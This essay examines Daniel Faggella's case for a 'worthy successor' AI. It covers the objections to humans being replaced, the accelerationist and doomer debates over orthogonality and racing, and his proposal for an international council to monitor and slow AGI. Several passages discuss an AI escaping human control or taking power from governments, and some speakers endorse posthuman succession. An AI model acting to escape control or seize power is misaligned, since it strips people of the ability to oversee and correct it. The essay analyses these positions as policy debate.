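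That last possibility casts doubt on the word "monopoly". Servers are located in some country and need its electricity, and a government with an army could seize them. Control of the substrate may therefore result from physical power as often as it leads to it. In the same essay for Emerj, Faggella cites a leaked Google memo warning that open-source developers were eroding the leading companies' advantages. If users could run their virtual worlds on their own machines, lotus eaters might be idle without anyone ruling them. "All competition" is also surely too strong, because countries will still want water and farmland.

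His evidence that people are already retreating comes largely from Japan. He points to its low birth rate, the reported million or more *hikikomori* who stay shut indoors for months, and a survey in which 30% of the men and 26% of the women were not looking for a relationship. These figures show that many people are withdrawing from one another, but not that screens are the cause. Faggella himself thinks that wealth without meaning first makes people unhappy, and virtual life then attracts them. Withdrawal is a minority habit now, but an entertaining enough virtual world might still make it normal.

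Nir Eyal, who writes about habit-forming products, told Faggella that companies have a selfish reason to protect their users. Cars had seat belts 17 years before regulations required them, because customers wanted to survive crashes, and Apple and Google added features that help people use their phones less. This incentive works when customers notice the harm. A lotus eater whose virtual world satisfied her completely would not complain, so the company would have no selfish reason to change it.

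Faggella can reconcile his warning about escapism with his hope of becoming a blissful sugar cube, though a cube that someone else can switch off seems a clear case of lotus eating. Lotus eaters today give up power they could have used, and other people take it. He forecasts that after AGI, humans would have no useful power to give up. The danger he sees in escapism, that the owner can unplug you, would be just as great, but he expects to have no alternative.

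### Objections to replacing people

The critic who compared AI succession to llamas taking over from chimpanzees objects to it because most of us would not let someone painlessly sterilise our families to make room for kinder and happier strangers. A mother doesn't love her son because he is the best child available, and she needn't give him up when a better one appears. At the New York symposium, Faggella warned against tying our moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes", as Vox quoted him. His warning doesn't address this objection, since the critic agrees that it would be hard to justify defining value in terms of biological humans.

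Faggella's criticism applies better to Yampolskiy. According to Faggella, Yampolskiy thinks posthuman value doesn't matter but the continuation of his own bloodline does. Faggella is right to reject this, since a being that felt joy would matter whoever its parents were. But people can accept that strangers' children matter and still put their own first.

Partiality has limits. We also inherit a desire to crush our rivals, which we try not to act on. Parents can love an adopted child as much as a biological one, so people might come to love an artificial successor too. The critic would accept a very gradual transformation if each generation endorsed the next and every generation mattered for its own sake. Faggella's picture of humanity as a torch is hard to reconcile with that last condition, because a torch matters only for the flame it carries.

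Faggella has noticed how strong these attachments are. He told Koetsier that most of the executives he meets avoid the subject because they want to believe that their children will be enjoying the family lake house in 25 years. Faggella considers this a failure to face the future, but wanting one's children to have that life is also a good reason to oppose anything that might take it from them.

Carson argued in New York that nobody has to make this sacrifice. "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us," he told the symposium. Faggella replied that Carson was brave to enter probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The reply was gracious but didn't address the option. On the substance, Faggella would answer that a mind far beyond ours won't remain a tool for long, and that if it were conscious we would have no right to keep it as one.

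The second half of that answer leaves room for Carson's option. Bengio told Faggella in 2015 that people could choose whether to build self-awareness into intelligent machines. If he is right, they could build machines that cure diseases but have no interests that anyone could violate. The first half is harder for Carson to answer. A very capable machine without feelings is safe only while people control it. If they lost control, their successor would be Forge, the brilliant AI with no experiences. Carson's option therefore needs reliable control or a firm limit on what the machines can do.

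Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article about the symposium, thinks successionists misunderstand value. In Samuel's view, things are valuable only to someone, humans are valuable to humans, and there is no cosmic vantage point from which to declare us obsolete. Yet a conscious successor would be someone too, and its life could be valuable to it, so Samuel's principle doesn't favour humans over every other possible mind. It does imply that not building a successor would be no loss to the universe itself.

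Samuel doesn't want humanity to stay fixed either. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo urges people to "remain profoundly human", which Samuel finds insufficient because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the older view "the naive version of humanism". Samuel wants a new humanism for deciding which changes to embrace and which to refuse. Faggella would probably welcome that question, since it is close to his own, but he would not let the answer depend on what is good for humans. A humanist of Samuel's kind could refuse many of the changes Faggella predicts, such as editing people's drives to make them work harder, without forbidding all enhancement.

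On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, Samuel and the host Sean Illing also discussed how successionism borrows from religious ideas of salvation. The resemblance is real, and Koetsier compared the sugar cube to a "digital simulated heaven", though unlike heaven as usually imagined, it can end when whoever controls it needs the space. A belief can resemble a religion and still be true, so the resemblance explains successionism's appeal better than it refutes it.

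Another objection is that nobody has asked the people who would be replaced. After the symposium, a biologist told Samuel's group that only a select few would survive a merger with AI. A researcher from a major AI company said cheerfully that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human text. Samuel expects the average person to find such views repugnant.

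The fact that nobody consults goldfinches about sewers does little to help Faggella here, because humans, unlike goldfinches, can understand the question, and they have to decide while they still have the power to refuse. A better reply for Faggella is that future people can't consent to anything, so keeping humanity as it is also imposes a choice on them. That imposition is less serious, however, because our descendants could build a successor later if they wanted one, but could not easily undo one that we had built.

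In his substrate essay for Emerj, Faggella suggested a global voting system in virtual reality that might give ordinary people a veto over bodies such as the United Nations. Such a system could also be used to ask people about succession, though he did not propose a vote on it. He wanted AI systems to serve humans until "we're ready" to hand over the baton, which would require someone to determine whether humans were ready.

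Such a vote might come too late to matter. If people fade out as Faggella describes, nobody may ever propose one. One person might find an AI friend easier than a human one, another might decide against having children, and a third might spend most of the week in a world made just for him. Each could have consented to everything that happened to them without anyone having agreed to the end of humanity.

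## What does Faggella want governments and AI laboratories to do?

Faggella looks forward to a posthuman mind, but he wants governments to slow the development of AGI so that people can choose their successor deliberately. A race would take that choice away from them and reward whoever builds AGI first, whether or not the machine is worthy.

Suppose a laboratory needs two years to find out whether its new system is conscious and how its values change as it learns. If its closest rival is six months behind, the laboratory can spend only six months on these questions before it loses its lead. Even if nine laboratories out of ten were willing to take the full two years, the tenth would finish first, and a worthier machine that arrived later would have to take power from one that already had it. If a treaty made all ten wait, none of them would lose its place by being careful.

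Faggella complained to Wired that incentives keep the big laboratories quiet about what AGI may do to humanity. He is only partly right. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They can evidently discuss extinction as a danger to avoid, but it is harder for them to discuss whether they would ever want a machine to take over. Saying yes would alarm customers and regulators, and saying no would mean promising to limit their company's main product.

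### The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix

Faggella's Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix (ITPM) is a three-by-three grid of opinions about AGI. One axis is the future that people want as AI becomes more powerful, and the other is how they would get there. He presented the grid at a summit in Panama City and then discussed it in London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella* (2024). The hosts, David Wood and Calum Chace, pointed out that anyone who sees only "accelerationists" and "doomers" is missing most of the options. "Doomer" is a common and sometimes hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower everyone.

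The views of two people who debated each other in May 2026 illustrate how such a grid works. Lumpenspace (a pseudonym) is a prominent accelerationist. Liron Shapira hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and wants to pause AI. The table divides each axis into three options. Its wording and placements are illustrative, based on what the three men have argued rather than copied from Faggella's own chart.

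| | Humans stay much as they are | Humans change but their values still guide the future | Posthuman minds set their own course |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open competition** | Companies race to sell better tools | Anyone can buy an enhancement | The most capable mind inherits the future (Lumpenspace) |
| **National rules** | Each country limits AI at home | Each country licenses its own enhancements | A government backs its own successor |
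| **International control** | A permanent treaty forbids AGI | A pause lasts until people can build AGI safely (Shapira) | Countries search together for a worthy successor (Faggella) |

Faggella agrees with accelerationists such as Lumpenspace about eventually handing the future to posthuman AI, but he agrees with Shapira about restraining AI now. The agreement with Shapira matters more for the next few years, because governments have to decide whether to restrain AI long before anyone can hand over the future. Faggella should therefore side on most AI policy votes with people who want a pause.

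The grid treats ends and means as independent, but some combinations are unstable. If one government backs its own successor, others will probably do the same, and national rules then give way to open competition between countries. The grid also leaves out how likely people think a disaster is. Two people who want the same distant future may disagree completely about policy if one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 50%.

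### The quarrel with accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no restraint. Its best-known advocate, who posts as Beff Jezos, appeals to thermodynamics. Lumpenspace has no major disagreement with e/acc but cares more about intelligence and evolution, and told Shapira he is on "Team Intelligence".

He put the chance that no biological humans will exist at around 30%, and expected that to happen within about two generations. He is untroubled by this because he thinks there is almost no chance of a universe without value. Shapira, in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, pressed him for his reasons, which run roughly as follows:

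1. From ants to mice to people, goals become more varied and easier to revise as intelligence increases.
2. An agent that seeks more intelligence will outcompete an agent that seeks anything else.
3. So an AI able to defeat humanity will not spend its victory on something as boring as paperclips.

Lumpenspace doesn't claim the winner will be moral by our standards. Our ancestor *Australopithecus* would have found a modern city terrifying, and he is glad it never had the chance to align us. He thinks it would be mean to hobble a mind capable of greater beauty and complexity just because we want to understand it.

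The two men disagree mainly about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Shapira accepts it. He imagines that someone tells a program to make paperclips, and that the program is superhumanly good at finding ways to achieve goals. Nobody has programmed it to get bored, so he sees no reason for it to stop after twenty years and take up something more interesting.

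Shapira also answers the argument from competition. He argues that a machine that wanted only copies of itself would still seek intelligence, because intelligence would help it win. It could keep intelligent guards at the edge of its territory and researchers to study aliens, while the middle held only dumb copies. Lumpenspace replied that no agent can keep improving itself without changing what it wants. He thinks that in nature, creatures have always come to pursue useful means for their own sake.

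He has some evidence for this, since evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, yet people now use condoms. But the example also counts against racing to build such a mind. If a mind's goals can drift from those of the process that made it, laboratories can't know what it will end up wanting. Its new goals might be wonderful, like art, or they might be squalid. Shapira's example of a brilliant chef who devotes his life to sushi shows that intelligent beings can also have narrow goals.

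Faggella agrees with Lumpenspace that humans are not the peak of intelligence and that better things may follow us. But Lumpenspace told Shapira that he doesn't care whether what comes next is a worthy successor, or a successor at all, because he expects it to bring far more value regardless. Faggella's case depends on the possibility that it won't bring that value.

Competition may favour intelligence without favouring consciousness, which Faggella also requires. Forge, which feels nothing, would do very well in a market, because customers pay for cures and software whether or not the system that produces them has experiences. A system that could suffer might be a liability, since its owner might face laws about how to treat it. To answer Faggella, an accelerationist would have to show that, contrary to Bengio's view, consciousness comes automatically with enough intelligence.

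Another argument for speed is that faster AGI is the best hope of survival for the 8 billion people alive today, as Chase Mann claimed on a June 2024 episode of *Doom Debates*. Shapira answered that pausing has the higher expected value for everyone. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of those alive. Even if AGI would abolish death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would, on average, save more of these lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of AGI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

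Shapira thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2050, so he can easily believe that a well-used year would do this, though a year of waiting in which nobody learned anything would not. Faggella can accept the calculation, but it gives him less reason to wait than Shapira has, because he expects people to fade out eventually even if AGI doesn't kill them. He wants the delay mainly because it could improve what comes after humans.

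### Common ground with the doomers

Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and Shapira says his own position is similar. Faggella shares their belief that a race could end in catastrophe and that countries need to coordinate to stop it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems, interviewed him in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). The host asked whether humanity should eventually create AGI, and Faggella considers "eventually" the important word in that question.

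He also needs at least a weak version of the orthogonality thesis. If greater intelligence guaranteed better goals, the winner of a race would be worthy, and he would have no reason to want the race slowed. But the thesis may conflict with his hope that greater minds will discover values humans have missed, which requires that intelligence help in finding what is good. He can hold both views if a more capable mind can recognize more of what is good without necessarily caring about it, as a con artist may understand kindness without being kind.

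Shapira and Faggella disagree less about the final goal than their labels suggest. Shapira considers himself a transhumanist. When he brought up Faggella's idea in the debate with Lumpenspace, he said he was open in principle to a future without biological humans, provided it contained something like uploaded people or other digital descendants. He objects that people who talk this way tend to "open the door too wide". He named Robin Hanson as the champion of calling whatever comes next our descendants, and warned that people can end up endorsing whatever conquers everything in the next 10 or 20 years, even if it is worth no more than a cancer.

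This is a better criticism of Lumpenspace than of Faggella, who would call the cancer an unworthy successor. Still, it shows a real danger in Faggella's phrase. A company under pressure to release its machine could declare it worthy, and an outsider would struggle to prove the company wrong because Faggella's definition depends on what a person would gladly prefer.

Shapira's own rough test was to imagine giving a full description of modern life to every human who has ever lived. He guessed that at least 20% would say we had done well overall. Many would dislike particular things, such as the acceptance of homosexuality, but would recognise the society as good. In his terms, human morality can bend but shouldn't snap. Lumpenspace thought most of these people would be horrified.

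Neither can run the survey, but the test shows where Faggella differs from the doomers. A successor's first values might pass it if its designers were careful. Faggella expects those values to keep changing until humans can no longer understand them, and he would still want the successor to continue. Shapira would presumably want to stop it before that point. Yudkowsky would allow it to continue only if humanity, on full reflection, would endorse the result.

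### A council of nations

Faggella sets out a plan for coordination in Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*. The title refers to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which mostly aim to relieve suffering. Faggella finds these relatively easy to agree on, since few people oppose ending hunger. But they give governments no guidance on what kinds of mind should exist in a thousand years, so he proposes two further goals.

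The first goal is to agree on a "North Star". Countries would sort possible futures into the probably beneficial and the probably detrimental. They wouldn't have to pick a final destination, and they could correct their course as they learned more. The second goal is what Faggella calls transparency and steering. A council of nations would decide which kinds of AI and brain enhancement are safe to explore for now, monitor companies and countries, and direct research towards the shared priorities. He uses the United Nations as a reference point but doesn't insist that it run the council.

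Faggella thinks international coordination is likely, though "by no means certain", to produce a better outcome than leaving each country to itself. Countries wouldn't need to repeat one another's experiments, he argues, and everyone would hear about new dangers sooner. Countries that disagreed, about designer babies for example, would have somewhere to argue before resorting to fighting. He admits that the whole plan is unreasonably optimistic, but says that many people once thought the United Nations impossible.

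Monitoring is the hardest part technically. No inspector could read the code on every computer in the world, especially computers that aren't connected to a network. So Faggella wants the council to watch proxies for dangerous research, though he doesn't settle which ones. Large collections of AI chips are an obvious candidate, because they need buildings and a lot of electricity. But developers keep learning to do more with the same chips, so a limit that is safe one year may be too loose the next.

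Faggella mentions the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as limited precedents. Irakli Beridze, who directs a United Nations centre for AI and robotics, doubts that they help much. In *Irakli Beridze*, an episode in the governance series of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, Beridze said that chemical weapons were narrow, outdated and ultimately unwanted, whereas advanced AI has countless uses, improves quickly and appeals to everyone. A treaty could try to ban only machines beyond anyone's control, which nobody wants, but such a machine might be curing diseases before it escaped control.

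The countries and companies closest to AGI have the most to lose from a treaty, and their consent to it matters most. Faggella expects them to oppose international oversight, demand permanent seats if it comes anyway, and keep the most advanced research at home. He thinks some companies may embrace oversight early, once it seems inevitable, to gain an advantage over competitors. He expects weaker countries to want slower progress and a share of the projects.

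An appeal to self-interest might persuade governments and AI laboratories not to race. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leaves less chance for safety research to succeed. It also argues that winning may not allow a country to dominate the losers, and that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, is a workable alternative.

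The second part conflicts with Faggella's substrate monopoly thesis. A president who believed that control of the right computers meant control of human destiny would have a strong reason to race. Faggella's better argument is that a mind far beyond ours would soon take control of those computers from the president. If Faggella can convince governments of this, each has a reason to stop even if it is ahead.

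Faggella's timetable has changed more than his plan. The Emerj essay assumes that much of humanity will have enhanced brains in 20 to 40 years and that superintelligence is reasonably likely within the century, which would leave decades for diplomacy. By 2024 he was talking of two or three years. On that timetable, the order of his two goals looks wrong, because countries will probably take longest to agree on what should replace us. They could start by monitoring and limiting the most dangerous projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 despite their ideological differences.

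An expert panel convened by former presidents of the UN General Assembly took this more direct approach. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the panel's report in May. The panel warned that a competitive rush to AGI increases the risk of accidents, misuse and weaponisation. A government can accept that warning without having an opinion on posthuman minds.

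### Asking voters for a successor

Governments would find it much harder to adopt Faggella's North Star if it aimed for a posthuman future, since most of their citizens would probably reject that goal. He expects a "political singularity", the moment when the public realises that the most important political question is whether to build a godlike AI, and on what terms. That might give governments the will to act, but it might also produce an overwhelming vote for keeping AI as a tool.

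Faggella's list of possible futures includes one in which the world bans brain enhancement and limits AI so that humans as they are remain the most advanced intelligence for as long as possible. This is close to the eternal hominid kingdom, and a fair process might well choose it. He hopes the process will be "rather democratic", but he also writes of scenarios that "most (or many)" people would find morally preferable. The words "or many" make a large difference, because a billion people would count as many even if seven billion disagreed with them.

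Faggella could try to persuade the majority, and the hindsight argument might win some of them over. If he failed, he would have to accept their decision or look for a way around it. Going around it would mean using the council to get governments to consent to something their citizens had refused. It would also probably fail, because voters who discovered the plan would have good reason to want their governments to leave the treaty.

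This difficulty doesn't apply to the slowdown itself. Someone who wants AI to remain a tool, someone who fears extinction and someone who wants a worthy successor can all support the same limits for different reasons, though they would later disagree about how the limits should end.

Suppose nine members of a 15-member council want to keep a ban on AGI and six want to lift it. If lifting the ban takes a two-thirds vote, which is ten members, the ban will stay. If it lapses after ten years unless two-thirds vote to renew it, it will end. The members have the same opinions in both cases, so whether anyone may build a successor depends only on the rule. Shapira would presumably insist on the first rule. Voters who don't want a successor have reason to ask Faggella which rule he prefers before they join his campaign.
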